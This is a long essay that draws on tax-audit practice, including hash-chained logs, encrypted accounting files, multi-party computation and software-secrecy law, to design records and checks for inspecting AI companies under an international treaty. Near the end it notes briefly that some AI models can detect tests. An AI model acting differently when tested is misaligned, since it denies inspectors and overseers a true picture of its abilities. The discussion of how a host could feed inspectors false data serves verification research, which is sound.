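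Longer scripts are much harder to review. Auditors in the 1970s found it hopeless to read company programs with tens of thousands of lines, and a company would have the same trouble with a long script from an inspector. The two sides could agree on a restricted language with no commands for changing records or sending data over a network. The company would then mainly have to check what the script reads, what it returns and how long it might run.

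The host also needs to know that the script it reviewed is the one that runs. Each side can calculate a hash of the file, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one character. If the hashes match just before the run, the host knows that nobody has swapped the script. This check is less reassuring for the inspector, because a dishonest host could calculate the right hash and then run a different program.

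A host that reads the script also learns what the inspector is looking for, which is a reason to publish some tests and keep others secret.

### Common tools and repeated analyses

German tax officials use IDEA, a commercial program, so a company that doubts a result can buy the program, load the same data and repeat the test. Many auditors also use IDEA, so they have had many chances to notice its faults.

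But a company that trusts IDEA still has to check how the official used it. If the official searched the wrong column, the result would be wrong even though the software worked correctly. Under an international agreement, governments would also have to agree on a supplier, and some might distrust software from a rival country.

If the analysis runs on the host's machine, inspectors can check the results by repeating some of the work elsewhere. Suppose the furniture maker runs 20 scripts and hands over the results. The official picks five scripts at random, obtains their data and reruns them on the authority's machine. If the company falsified four of the 20 results, there is a 72 percent chance that the official will rerun at least one of those scripts. If it falsified only one, the chance is 25 percent. The company has to commit to all 20 results before it learns which scripts the official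 will rerun, or it could falsify only the results that won't be checked.

If the two machines agree, the host probably did not alter that result after the script ran. But if the company had already deleted the uninvoiced deliveries from its records, both machines would give the same wrong answer.

### Logs that neither side can alter

German law forbids companies from changing an entry in their books in a way that hides the original content. A company that controlled the only log of its changes could break this rule without leaving a trace.

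A hash chain makes it harder to change an entry unnoticed. The system calculates a fingerprint of the first entry and stores it in the second. It then calculates a fingerprint of the second entry, including the stored fingerprint, and stores that in the third, and so on. If someone later changes the second entry, its fingerprint will no longer match the one in the third.

A host that controls the machine can still rewrite an entry and recalculate all the later fingerprints. To detect this, the inspector can collect the latest fingerprint every evening. It is only a few dozen characters long, and the inspector cannot read the entries from it. But if the host later rewrites an entry it covers, the recalculated fingerprint for that evening will not match the inspector's copy.

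The same log can record which files the inspector opened and which scripts ran. If the host and the inspector both keep the fingerprints, the inspector cannot later deny having opened the payroll files. This may discourage an inspector from taking too much, but it cannot recover data already taken. The log also does not help if the host enters false information, because the chain preserves entries whether or not they are true.

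### Audit code inside the system or outside it

An embedded audit module raises both fears, because the inspector's code runs inside a program that the host controls. *Continuous Auditing of Database Applications* (2018), a reprint of a 1989 paper, demonstrates such modules in programs that use the INGRES database system. The auditor uses a special interface to read what the modules capture, but the information is stored in the database itself, so a dishonest host's database administrator might be able to edit the auditor's evidence.

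Companies later replaced many of their own programs with ERP systems bought from suppliers. Debreceny and colleagues reported in 2005 that these systems offered little support for embedded modules. This is a serious practical obstacle because neither the auditor nor the host normally controls the supplier's code. Even if a supplier supports a module, the supplier's next update may break it.

The alternative is to monitor the system from outside. *Continuous Monitoring of Business Process Controls* (Alles, Brennan and colleagues, 2018; first published in 2006) describes a pilot at Siemens' US internal IT audit department. The pilot monitored controls, such as a rule that nobody may both order goods and approve the payment for them. The monitoring system was completely separate from Siemens' own business system and could only read from the application tier, the layer of programs between the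 database and the users' screens.

This design helps both sides. A separate monitor with read-only access cannot corrupt the orders, and auditors can change their tests without touching the software that runs the business. The separation also makes it harder for the people who run the business system to tamper with the monitor. But the monitor receives its data from the application tier, so anyone who rigged that tier could feed it false data. The auditors and the staff they monitored also worked for the same company, so the pilot is a weak test of the design against a host that wants to deceive outsiders.

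Alles and colleagues concluded that people greatly underestimate how much of an audit can be reduced to formal rules. Siemens already had an approved audit program, and following it closely saved time and money. But the team had to redesign parts of it to separate the checks software could do from those that needed human judgment.

They also had to prevent floods of alarms, so they arranged the alarms in a hierarchy and decided who should receive each kind based on their role. For example, if one wrong setting affects 500 accounts, a system manager could receive one alarm about the setting instead of 500 about the accounts. But someone has to decide which alarms to group, and a host that could influence this decision might hide a serious alarm by grouping it under a routine one.

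Singh and Best (2019) simulated continuous monitoring with a large sample of one organisation's accounts payable data. Their system turned business rules into automatic checks and found several anomalies that the organisation's internal auditors had missed in the same data. This suggests that inspectors can find a lot without putting code inside the host's programs. But the simulation could not show how monitoring would affect a busy live system or whether a dishonest host could evade it.

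A cautious approach would start with reports the host's system already produces and add closer monitoring only if those reports leave important questions unanswered.

### Why Germany certifies a till's security device but not bookkeeping software

An independent expert could test a program once and certify it for everyone, so that each host and inspector would not have to test it themselves. Germany has rejected this approach for bookkeeping software but adopted it for one component of cash registers.

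The Bundesministerium der Finanzen does not certify bookkeeping systems because there are too many of them, in too many combinations, and because whether a system keeps proper books also depends on its updates, settings, access rights and data. Suppose the furniture maker bought a certified program and then let a salesperson delete invoices. The company could now use the program to hide sales, even though it was the same one the expert had tested. A company therefore cannot get official approval of its bookkeeping system, either during an audit or in an advance ruling. It may consult private certificates when choosing software, but they do not bind the tax authority.

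A law passed in December 2016 takes a different approach to electronic tills. Since 1 January 2020, businesses have had to protect their till data with a certified technical security device, according to the Bundesministerium der Finanzen. The Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), Germany's cybersecurity agency, certifies these devices. The device gives each transaction a number and a digital signature, a code that only the device can produce for that transaction. If someone later deletes a sale, its number will be missing, and if they change the amount, the signature will no longer match.

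The two policies are consistent. The security device does one narrow job the same way in every shop, and the shopkeeper cannot change how it works, whereas bookkeeping software does hundreds of jobs and each company sets it up differently.

The certificate covers only what reaches the device, however. A restaurant could ring up some of its sales on a second, unregistered till.

People who design inspections of AI companies could copy the division between the device and the software around it. A company's research software probably changes too often to certify as a whole, but an outside laboratory could examine a small program that only signs each entry in an experiment log. The smaller the program and the less often it changes, the longer the certificate would remain useful. Inspectors would still have to check whether every experiment passed through the program.

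### How audit firms approve their own tools

Both sides also lose if an inspector's program contains a mistake, because the program may flag an honest company or miss a dishonest one. Audit firms deal with this mainly by testing their tools themselves.

In 2024 the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates auditors in Britain, asked the country's six largest audit firms (BDO, Deloitte, EY, Forvis Mazars, KPMG and PwC) how they check new software tools. According to the FRC's *Thematic Review* (2025), all six test a tool before using it widely. They may work out the expected result and compare it with the tool's output, or they may review its code. Specialists in audit methods also check that the tool suits the kind of audit the firm does. Firms often try a new tool on a few audits first, and some begin with less risky clients.

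Most of the firms have well-established procedures, but the FRC also found several gaps:

- Some firms had no formal written policy for part of the process.
- Only two recorded a tool's limitations on the approval form, while others left them to training and guidance.
- Some older tools had never gone through the current approval process, although the firms said they had tested them at the time.
- Firms generally relied on a tool's owner to notice when a change meant that it needed a new approval. Two asked owners to confirm this every year, and one required a new approval at least every three years.

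One-off scripts are probably the weakest part of the system. An audit team may write one, in Python or SQL for example, to answer a question about a single client. The central specialists do not normally approve it, so the team has to check its own work. Most firms required the team to fill in a form explaining how the script works and how they tested it, but some forms made this sound optional. The other firms were still setting up a procedure.

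An inspector at an AI company would probably need many such scripts, because each company stores its experiments differently. The inspector could ask a colleague who did not write a given script to test it on invented logs with known violations. Testing would take time during an inspection, but a false accusation could cause an international dispute.

None of the six firms formally measured whether its tools made audits better. Where they monitored a tool at all, they mostly counted the teams using it, typically to manage licences. The FRC relied largely on the firms' own answers and documents and looked at only a small sample of tools. So there is good evidence that large audit firms have approval procedures, but not that these procedures prevent many mistakes.

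Firms also did not usually check whether teams were using only approved, up-to-date tools. Instead, they tried to prevent the use of unapproved or outdated ones, for example by blocking unauthorized downloads and removing old versions from employees' computers. Prevention is easier when a tool runs online, because the firm can offer only the current version. An inspector who has to work offline at a company's premises would lose that advantage.

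AI makes approval harder. By 2024, some firms were using machine learning to search all of a company's journal entries for unusual patterns, and they told the FRC that their existing checks might not cover the extra risks. The regulator urged them to update their procedures as soon as possible. It wanted firms to consider, for instance, what data the model was trained on and whether auditors could understand its results.

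Audit firms have also begun to adopt generative AI and agentic AI, meaning systems that can carry out a series of tasks. The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance factsheet* lists current and potential uses, including matching documents to the transactions in a sample and sorting contracts. According to ACCA's *FRC guidance on AI tools in audit engagements*, how thoroughly a firm should check a tool depends on the tool and its purpose, and the firm remains accountable for the audit.

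An AI tool may also give different answers when auditors run it twice on the same records. If an inspector used such a tool to classify experiments, different results on two machines would no longer show that the host had altered something. The inspector could reduce this variation by keeping the model version and settings the same, or use AI only to pick documents for people to read.

### When the host controls the machine

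These remedies leave a serious problem if the analysis runs on a computer that the host controls. Suppose the furniture maker has read and approved the official's script for finding uninvoiced deliveries. The company could then install a program between the script and the database. When the script queries the deliveries table, the program returns a copy without the twelve uninvoiced ones. The script works as the official intended and returns an empty list. Its fingerprint is correct, and the log shows a normal run.

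If the official repeats the analysis elsewhere, the company can supply the same false table. Random checks help here only if the official can compare the table with something the company did not prepare for the inspection. The fingerprints of earlier log entries can make this possible, because a company that logged the twelve deliveries at the time cannot remove them unnoticed. But if the company began falsifying its records before the official collected the first fingerprint, the official would need records from customers, carriers or banks.

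An AI company's internal experiments may have no such outside witnesses, so inspectors could try to depend less on the company's machine. They could bring their own computer or have special verification hardware installed in the data centre. The company would then have to connect equipment it does not control to its most valuable data. It could ask to examine the equipment first, but the inspectors would have to make sure nobody altered it during the examination.

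## Protecting the company's secrets

An inspector learns things the company would rather keep private even when the software works perfectly. An official checking the furniture maker's VAT needs its invoices, which show who its customers are and what each one pays. A competitor with that information could offer each customer a lower price.

Rules can limit what inspectors see, for example by hiding customers' names. They can limit what inspectors take away, by keeping records on the premises or requiring inspectors to delete their copies. They can also limit what inspectors do with what they learn, usually by forbidding them to disclose it. A disclosure ban is the easiest of these rules to adopt because the inspection itself doesn't have to change, but it works only if everyone who reads the records obeys it.

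### Secrecy duties and deletion

American tax secrecy relies heavily on punishment. Anyone who discloses a tax return, or information the IRS has gathered about one, without authorization commits a felony punishable by a fine of up to $5,000, up to five years in prison, or both. The taxpayer can also sue for damages. Other government agencies can receive tax information only if they satisfy the IRS that they will keep it safe.

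Financial auditors also have to keep their clients' affairs confidential, but a tax authority can override this. In *United States v. Arthur Young Company* (1984), the IRS wanted an accounting firm's tax accrual workpapers, which are an auditor's notes on how much more tax a client might owe if the IRS challenged its return. The U.S. Supreme Court let the IRS have them, so what a company told its auditor could reach the tax authority. The court saw no good reason to give the IRS less access than the securities regulator or a private plaintiff would have.

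Treaty inspectors could face the same pressure from their own governments. If a national court or intelligence service can order an inspector to hand over notes, a foreign AI company has little reason to rely on the inspector's promise of secrecy. An agreement would have to protect the notes from such orders.

In Germany, officials may use protected data that a company should have blacked out but handed over by mistake. This rule gives companies a reason to be careful and avoids arguments about whether an official can ignore something already read. It also makes a single mistake irreversible, so a company with valuable secrets may black out too much. An AI agreement could instead require inspectors to return files they received by accident unless the files show a violation.

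German officials have to delete the data and return any disks or memory sticks no later than when the tax assessments can no longer be challenged. A dispute like the one over the Hamburg discotheque would therefore let the authority keep a company's files for more than a decade. The company also has no easy way to check that officials have deleted every copy.

Germany has loosened its limits on tax officials removing data from a company's premises. The 2019 rules said that officials should normally consult the company before taking a data carrier away. In 2024, the finance ministry dropped that sentence and confirmed that officials may keep and process the data on mobile devices anywhere. A company can encrypt its files for transfer, but officials must be able to decrypt them by the time they load them onto the authority's systems, so the company's encryption does not protect the stored copy.

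### The dispute over Tax Director

An IRS audit of an American bank led to a dispute over a software supplier's secrets, rather than those of the IRS or the bank. Norwest, a bank holding company with more than 300 subsidiaries, prepared its 1990 and 1991 returns with Tax Director, a program that the accounting firm Arthur Andersen licensed to about 700 companies. Andersen's contract said that the program contained trade secrets and forbade Norwest to let anyone else use it.

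During its audit of Norwest, the IRS asked for a copy of the program Tax Director, according to the federal appeals court ruling *United States of America v. Norwest Corporation* (Eighth Circuit, 1997). Norwest refused and handed over data files instead. An IRS computer specialist eventually opened the files but could not verify that they were accurate or complete. In May 1994 the IRS issued a summons for the program. Norwest and Andersen then demonstrated it for several hours with generic data, and Andersen wrote a separate program that would let the IRS read the files. They offered the separate program on condition that the IRS give up its demand for Tax Director, and the IRS declined.

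The two companies compared Tax Director to a calculator. They argued that it held no information about Norwest and so was not a record that the IRS could summon. The court disagreed, because the program sorted Norwest's figures and applied rules of its own, such as capping charitable deductions at 10 percent of taxable income. An Andersen employee testified that the program had other automatic functions but could not recall what they were.

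The court also refused to make the test stricter for trade secrets. The IRS could probably have matched Norwest's return to its books without the program, but it only had to show that the program might shed light on the return.

The trial court had given Andersen some protection by ordering the IRS to name the agents who would receive Tax Director, use it only for this audit, and afterwards return every copy and destroy its notes. The IRS denied that the court had the power to set these conditions but did not challenge them on appeal, so the appeals court did not rule on the question.

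### Section 7612 and source code

In July 1998, a year after the Norwest ruling, Congress added section 7612 to the tax code to protect software that the IRS examines. The ruling probably prompted the change. The Journal of Accountancy's *IRS Wants Companys Tax Return Software* reported that a court had for the first time enforced an IRS summons for the software behind a company's return, and Congress said it was worried that IRS examinations could accidentally reveal trade secrets.

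The law is strictest about source code, the text that programmers write and from which a computer produces the working program. Anyone who has it can see how the program works and copy its methods. The IRS can summon the source code of tax or accounting software only if all of the following are true:

- The IRS cannot otherwise check an item on the return, either from the company's records or by using the program and its data.
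- It identifies reasonably specifically which part of the code it needs.
- It determines that its need outweighs the risk of disclosing trade secrets.

The IRS weighs that risk itself, so the last condition may not restrain it much. The first two conditions are stronger, but an owner cannot use them to stall indefinitely. The law treats them as met if the IRS formally asks both the taxpayer and the software's owner for the material and does not get it within 180 days.

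Section 7612's conditions do not apply to criminal tax investigations, to software that a company wrote mainly for its own use, or to software with no accounting or tax purpose. In *U.S. v. Cox* (1999), in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas, the IRS sought the source code of 27 products that the software company BMC had marketed in Europe. These products fell outside the conditions because they were goods BMC sold, not tax or accounting software. An AI company's training code would fall outside them too, so a treaty that copied section 7612 word for word would leave out the code that most needs protection.

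The rules on handling software are broader, and cover any program the IRS obtains from a taxpayer during an examination. Devlin (2005), in *Scanning Project*, a memorandum by an IRS lawyer, explains them for cases in which a company stores its records with custom-made software that the IRS cannot buy:

- Before anyone sees the software, the IRS gives the company and the software's owner a list of everyone who will have access.
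- It keeps the software in a secure place, numbers every copy and certifies in writing that there are no others.
- It uses the software only for that taxpayer's examination and any appeal, court case or criminal investigation that follows.
- It does not decompile the software, which would mean reconstructing source code from the working program.
- At the end, it returns all copies and wipes them from its disks. Everyone who had access certifies, under penalty of perjury, that they have returned everything and made no other copies.
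- An outside contractor signs a secrecy agreement to which the software's owner is also a party, and may not help develop similar software for two years.

As a further protection, source code stays at the owner's place of business unless the owner agrees or a court orders otherwise, and the owner provides the equipment for analysing it. The IRS can therefore run a custom-made program on its own machines but normally has to read the source code on the owner's equipment.

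The list of names and the signed certificates would help investigators after a leak, because they would have few suspects. But experts would still remember what the code contained. Congress accepted that the IRS could keep using knowledge from an examination if it did not disclose the software or other protected information. The two-year ban deals with this problem for contractors, but it does not cover an IRS employee who resigns to join a software company.

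For AI inspections, such a ban would have to cover every inspector who reads code, because competitors would like to hire anyone able to understand an AI company's training methods. A two-year ban might be long enough for many of those methods to become outdated, but few good researchers would accept the job unless someone paid them during those two years. The ban would also be hard to enforce against a government that quietly debriefed its own inspectors when they came home.

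### Portugal's locked accounting files

Portugal has designed a way to collect companies' accounts without being able to read all of them. The government wanted every company to file its accounting records in SAF-T format each year, so that the tax authority could fill in part of the company's annual return. In 2019, parliament required companies to exclude fields that were of little relevance or disproportionate to that purpose, including data that could breach their duties of secrecy. The Diário da República's *Decreto-Lei n.º 48/2020, de 3 de agosto* (2020), a decree in Portugal's official gazette, sets out how this should work:

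1. The company's accounting program sends its tax number and the year to the Imprensa Nacional-Casa da Moeda (INCM), the state-owned mint and printing house. INCM returns a secret key.
2. The program produces the complete file and calculates its fingerprint, called a checksum.
3. The program encrypts the sensitive fields with the key. The company submits the encrypted file and the checksum to the tax authority.
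4. The tax authority checks the file and adds up the entries by type of account. It then deletes the details from its databases and stores the file in compressed form.
5. If the authority later inspects the company, it has to notify the company first. It can then ask INCM for the key, and INCM has to tell the company that the authority has obtained it.
6. The authority decrypts the file and uses the checksum to confirm that it matches the original.

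The encryption runs on the company's own system, in software from its usual supplier, and the state pays for the key service. The table shows what would happen to some invented entries if the furniture maker were Portuguese.

| Field | In the company's file | In the tax authority's copy before an inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Customer number | C-0172 | C-0172 |
| Customer's name and address | Vogt Legal, Lisbon | Unreadable |
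| Date of entry | 5 January | 5 January |
| Description of entry | Desks for new office | Unreadable |
| Employee who made the entry | User 14 | Unreadable |
| Amount | €2,850 | €2,850 |

The decree hides almost everything about customers and suppliers except their numbers and account codes. It also hides the descriptions of accounts, journals, entries and taxes. The amounts stay visible, so the authority can still add up the accounts.

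The authority may use only the totals, not the details, to choose companies for inspection or send them warnings. This gives companies more privacy, but the authority could miss a suspicious entry hidden in the totals.

The most useful idea here for AI inspections is that a company files a record on schedule, which commits it to the contents before inspectors can read all of them. The furniture maker could not later replace Vogt Legal with another customer, because the decrypted file would show the original name. An AI company could file its experiment logs in the same way and reveal the details only if inspectors had grounds to ask.

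But INCM belongs to the Portuguese state, so a company has to trust one public body not to help another improperly. Companies may accept that within their own country, but an AI company is very unlikely to accept a key holder controlled by a rival government. The parties to a treaty might therefore have to split the key among several countries so that none could use it alone.

Each key also opens a company's whole file for a year, so an official with a question about one customer can read about all of them. Separate keys for separate projects would suit an AI company better. The visible fields might also let a competitor recognise a large customer from the dates and amounts, or an important AI project from the computing power it used.

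A dishonest company could also encrypt false entries or gibberish. The authority would discover the gibberish only when it used the key, perhaps years later, and might never notice plausible false entries. Opening a few files at random each year would discourage gibberish. The files remain in storage until the end of the fifteenth year after the one they cover, and the authority then has six months to destroy them. The encryption therefore has to withstand attacks for about fifteen years.

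Nobody yet knows how well this works, because companies have not yet had to make these filings. The decree scheduled the first ones for 2021. According to a 2025 analysis by Portugal's professional body for accountants (Ordem dos Contabilistas Certificados, *Análise ao Orçamento do Estado para 2026*), the duty now begins with the accounts for 2027, which companies will file in 2028 or later. Portugal's monthly invoice reports are separate and already compulsory.

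### Estonia's attempt to check invoices without reading them

Estonia tested a more ambitious design, in which officials would learn which companies looked suspicious without seeing the invoices of the others. *How the Estonian Tax and Customs Board Evaluated a Tax Fraud Detection*, by Bogdanov, Jõemets and colleagues, traces the design to unpaid VAT, which the tax board estimated in 2013 at more than €220 million a year. About 9,700 of the 72,000 registered taxpayers were under suspicion, and checking one year's risky transactions with the existing methods would have taken eleven years.

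Estonia's government proposed that companies report their invoices every month for each partner with whom they did more than €1,000 of business. The tax board could compare what sellers and buyers declared. The Estonian Traders Association objected to the cost and the security risk. The tax board had high staff turnover, and a departing official could copy the database to help a future business. In December 2013, President Toomas Hendrik Ilves vetoed the law, complaining partly that it would create "a database containing almost all of Estonia's business secrets".

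Bogdanov and colleagues worked with the tax board on a prototype that used secure multi-party computation, which lets several computers calculate a result together without any of them seeing the data. Each company would split every amount into three random-looking numbers, called shares, and send one to each of three servers. The tax board would run one server, the Traders Association another, and a government registry centre under the Ministry of Justice the third.

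Suppose the furniture maker declares sales of €7,000 to a shop, but the shop declares purchases of €9,000 from it. In this simplified version, everyone keeps only the last four digits of any sum. To split 7,000, the furniture maker's computer picks two random numbers, 2,314 and 8,905. It then chooses 5,781 as the third, because the three add up to 17,000, whose last four digits are 7,000. The shop's computer splits 9,000 in the same way.

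| | Tax board's server | Traders Association's server | Registry centre's server | Last four digits of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seller's declared sales | 2,314 | 8,905 | 5,781 | 7,000 |
| Buyer's declared purchases | 6,120 | 4,477 | 8,403 | 9,000 |
| Purchases minus sales | 3,806 | 5,572 | 2,622 | 2,000 |

Each server subtracts its own two shares, adding 10,000 if the answer is negative. Only the combined result shows that the declarations differ by €2,000. The tax board learns nothing about the sale from its own share, 2,314, because that number would have been just as likely if the sale had been worth €50.

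In the real system, the servers would jointly test whether the buyer had declared more than the seller and give the tax board only a risk score, so the board would not see even the €2,000. That comparison is harder than subtraction because the servers have to exchange disguised numbers many times. If a company looked risky, the tax board would request its detailed records from the company or, if the other hosts agreed, from the system.

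The prototype tested for mismatches like this one, for companies whose listed invoices covered too little of their total declared sales, and for companies that traded with a risky partner. If it had flagged as many companies as the tax board already suspected, more than 62,000 others would have kept their invoices secret.

The three hosts could read everything if they pooled their shares, so companies would have to trust the Traders Association never to do this with the tax board. The prototype also used a faster version of the technique that assumes each server follows the agreed program. The developers planned extra checks to compensate. The other hosts could block the tax board if it tried to extract secrets through repeated queries.

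Keeping the data private does not ensure that they are accurate, either. The mismatch test works because buyer and seller report the same sale separately. Most of an AI company's internal experiments have no second report, so the technique could search the logs privately but could not detect a missing log.

### Why the tax board did not adopt it

Bogdanov and colleagues tested the prototype with invented data for up to 2,000 companies, on three servers linked by a fast local network. From these tests they estimated that it could process a month of Estonian invoices, 50 million transactions from 80,000 companies, in ten days on about €20,000 worth of hardware. The tax board, which was processing VAT returns in three days, found ten days slow. The developers thought they could make the prototype about ten times faster, which would have solved the problem, but had not yet done so.

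The tax board's risk analysts had a more basic objection. They normally kept their tests secret, but everyone who ran a server would have to know what it was calculating. The board would therefore have had to agree on its tests with an association of the companies it was testing. The director general liked the idea of involving taxpayers more but said the board would have to change its working methods considerably. AI inspectors would also have to reveal their tests if an AI company, or its government, ran one of the servers.

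Meanwhile, the president accepted a revised law that gave companies more time to prepare and dealt with other concerns. The tax board no longer needed encryption to get its data, and it went ahead with an ordinary database. Its representatives had agreed that the encrypted system was more secure than any existing alternative, but the board evidently cared more that the system was slower and kept the board's own tests less secret.

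Several of the prototype's developers worked for Cybernetica, which makes the Sharemind software the prototype used, so they had an interest in a favourable account. Later work suggests that speed is becoming less of an obstacle. *Students and Taxes* (2016) describes how statisticians used Sharemind on ten million real tax records to study whether students who worked during their degrees were less likely to graduate on time. Cybernetica's *Easily Discover Tax and VAT Fraud with Sharemind Technologies* reports that running such calculations on rented cloud servers can be very cheap. But a study of students has a fixed question that everyone can know in advance, whereas an inspector looking for cheats often needs to follow up a surprising result with a question that nobody has agreed on yet.

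### Two leaks from tax authorities

Tax authorities have lost data both to outsiders and to people they trusted. In July 2019, it emerged that a hacker had stolen data on about five million people from the National Revenue Agency of Bulgaria, a country of around seven million. The agency began collecting large companies' ledgers in 2026. In the United States, Charles Littlejohn, an IRS contractor, copied the tax records of Donald Trump and thousands of other wealthy Americans and gave them to journalists. A judge sentenced Littlejohn to five years in prison in January 2024.

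The table shows how far each design would help in similar cases.

| Design | A hacker breaks into the inspector's storage | An insider copies records |
|---|---|---|
| German deletion rule | The hacker gets only data from cases that are still open | No help until officials delete the data |
| Section 7612 for source code | There is normally no code to steal, though notes may be at risk | The insider has to copy the code on the owner's premises, and investigators have a short list of suspects |
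| Portuguese encryption | The hidden fields are unreadable without INCM's key | The insider can read hidden fields only in files that the authority has unlocked |
| Estonian three-server design | Shares from one server reveal nothing | The insider sees risk scores and the detailed records of flagged companies |

Secrecy law alone would have done little to stop the theft in Bulgaria, since someone willing to break into a government computer is already willing to break the law. The Portuguese and Estonian designs would protect data better because a hacker would have to break into several organisations. This advantage shrinks if the organisations share software or a contractor, since one flaw might then expose them all.

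An insider is harder to stop, because an inspection requires somebody to read the suspicious records. These designs can at most reduce the number of records each person can reach, and false alarms increase that number. If a test wrongly flags one company in a hundred, the Estonian system would open the invoices of about 800 honest companies out of 80,000. That is far better than opening all of them, but those 800 companies would still be exposed to an insider.

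### Whether punishment can make up for a lost secret

Littlejohn received the maximum sentence for one count of unauthorized disclosure. The punishment may deter other contractors, but it could not make the records private again.

The loss would be greater for a company whose value depends on a secret. Suppose an AI company spent €200 million developing a training method and an inspector passed it to a competitor. A $5,000 fine would be trivial by comparison. The company could sue for damages, but it would have to show that the competitor got the method from the inspector. The competitor could plausibly say that its own researchers had found it, since independent discovery is fairly common in research. Even if the company won, few individual inspectors could pay €200 million.

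Governments could set up a compensation fund that pays without proof of who leaked the secret. But companies would then have a reason to blame inspectors for leaks by their own employees, and the fund would need a way to value a method that nobody has ever sold. Criminal penalties work only if a court can reach the offender. If an inspector acted on their own government's orders, that government would be unlikely to hand them over for trial.

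Compensation could not undo the wider damage either. If the leaked method made AI systems more capable, payment might satisfy the company, but other developers could go on using the method. The agreement would then have helped to spread AI research that it was meant to slow.

Sanctions are probably enough to protect records such as electricity bills, whose disclosure would do limited harm. For training code and experimental results, an agreement would need to rely mainly on limiting what inspectors see and take away. Keeping this material on the company's premises would follow the American rule for source code, but inspectors would again depend on a machine that the company controls.

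## Deciding what records an AI company would have to hand over

Inspectors can ask for records only from organisations they know about, so Scher treats declared organisations separately from covert projects. Under an agreement, a developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic would declare itself and stop its frontier research, but it could keep running its existing models for customers. It would still have the chips and skilled staff to do prohibited research, so inspectors would want records of how it used them. A secret government laboratory would submit no records, so Scher would rely mainly on whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to find one.

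### Records on request and records in advance

Scher's catalogue includes a fairly light arrangement in which declared organisations keep records of their important activities and hand over those inspectors request. The records could include meeting notes, code changes and lists of what ran on the company's chips. Scher expects this to be more palatable than a resident auditor but considers the evidence weaker. As with Norway's accounting files, a dishonest company would have time to edit the records before handing them over.

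Scher's alternative is a signed ledger of the company's code. Inspectors could detect later changes without reading the code if the company sent them a fingerprint of each new version.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty that would require much more in advance. The treaty measures a training run by the number of arithmetic operations the chips perform.

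| Operations in the training run | What the company must do |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | Nothing |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Report the run before starting, show inspectors all the code and data, estimate the operations and wait for approval |
| More than 10²⁴ | Not train the model |

Sixteen H100s (high-end Nvidia AI chips), which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take about a week to reach the lower limit and two years to reach the upper one.

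An American and a Chinese inspector would both have to approve the training run in writing, after checking that the training code uses only methods on an approved list. They could not take any data away from the site. If the company did not show them enough, it could not start the run. This would give the company a stronger reason to cooperate than most tax fines do, since a furniture maker that withholds its ledger can keep selling desks while it argues with the authorities.

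Keeping the code on site would be especially important under this draft, because the treaty's technical body would pass everything it receives to the American and Chinese governments without filtering it. A Chinese company that sent the body a copy of its code would in effect be sending it to the American government. The company should therefore hand over only records it could tolerate a rival reading.

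### A standard file for AI research

SAF-T, the standard file for accounting records, has no agreed AI counterpart yet. A simple one might have one row per job, meaning a piece of work that the company's scheduling software assigns to its chips. The table shows an invented row.

| Field | Invented entry | What inspectors could compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Job number | 48213 | The numbers before and after it |
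| Chips used | 8, with their serial numbers | The register of the company's chips |
| Start and end | 2 March, 09:00, to 5 March, 09:00 | Electricity readings for those chips |
| Code version | Fingerprint of the code | The signed code ledger |
| Data | Fingerprint of a set of customer-service conversations | The stored data |
| Model produced | M-2071, made from M-1980 | The stored model, or a released product |
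| Started by | AI agent 14, working for researcher 208 | Login records and an interview with the researcher |
| Purpose | Improve replies to customers | The code and the data |

This job used 8 chips for 72 hours, or 576 chip-hours. Some of the completeness checks from accounting would still work. The company would have to explain any gap in the sequence of job numbers, and inspectors could add up the chip-hours and compare the total with what the chips could have provided. The company could encrypt the purpose and the researcher's identity, as in Portugal's design.

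The "started by" field will matter more as AI systems do more of the research. Scher thinks they may do a substantial share of it, perhaps all, by the time an agreement takes effect. One agent could start a thousand jobs overnight without any employee knowing what each was for, so inspectors would have nobody to interview about them. The company should also keep the instructions that a person gave the agent.

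Even an accurate file would miss some research. A job listed as "running a model for customers" might be the model planning prohibited experiments, and its row would look like thousands of others. Work on a researcher's own laptop would not appear in the file.

### What could replace the customer's copy

An AI experiment leaves an outside record, like the buyer's copy of an invoice, only if the company rents its chips instead of using its own data centres. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that cloud providers add up each customer's jobs, check the total against the chip-hours they billed, and report it to US export officials or accredited auditors twice a year. Providers already have a reason to bill accurately. But a customer can spread its work over several providers, so the providers would have to share information.

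For those companies, inspectors could begin by counting the chips. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes how the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does this for nuclear material. A facility lists everything it holds, and the agency compares the list with what its inspectors find. Inspectors could check chips the same way. If a company had 10,000 chips in January, received 400 and scrapped 250, it should have 10,150 in April. If inspectors count only 10,000, the other 150 may be at a secret site.

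The draft treaty would require each country to update its register of large chip clusters at least every 90 days. A broken chip would count as working until officials certified its destruction, so a company could not just write off working chips as scrap. Krawec thinks hardware lists are a sound idea but rates their feasibility as low for now, because no international body has the power to demand them.

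Inspectors can work out how much computing a company could do by counting its chips. To find out how much it did, they could put electricity meters on the servers and see which chips were busy. Baker, Kulp and colleagues think inspectors could count chip-hours this way without much new research (*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, 2025). It's much harder to tell how much work a busy chip did, because chips run at anything from below 1 percent to around 90 percent of their theoretical speed, depending on the task and the code.

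A company could exploit this uncertainty by overstating its permitted work. Suppose it reports that a job took 1,000 chips for ten days, although 800 would have been enough. Its code may be inefficient, or it may have used the other 200 chips for something else. Inspectors could rerun part of the job to see how long it takes.

Honest companies' figures may not match either. Training software often repeats calculations to save memory. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a company that declares a run of 10²⁵ operations, but whose chips perform 1.5 × 10²⁵ because of these repeated calculations. Inspectors who didn't know about the repetition would see a 50 percent discrepancy and might suspect a large hidden project.

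The signed code ledger has a different weakness, in that it cannot show which code a particular job ran. Rerunning part of the job would help here too, if the result matched the stored model. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a more ambitious solution, in which secure processors would issue "receipts" showing what data AI chips processed and what they did with it. If the company could not forge them, these receipts would be the closest substitute for a customer's invoice. One unsolved problem is that a company might disguise the results of undeclared computing as training data.

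Inspectors could also examine the models a company releases. If a model is much more capable than its declared methods and computing can explain, the records probably omit some progress. Scher would treat this only as a reason to investigate, because researchers cannot reliably predict a model's abilities from its methods and computing, and some models can detect tests.

### Eight chips among ten thousand

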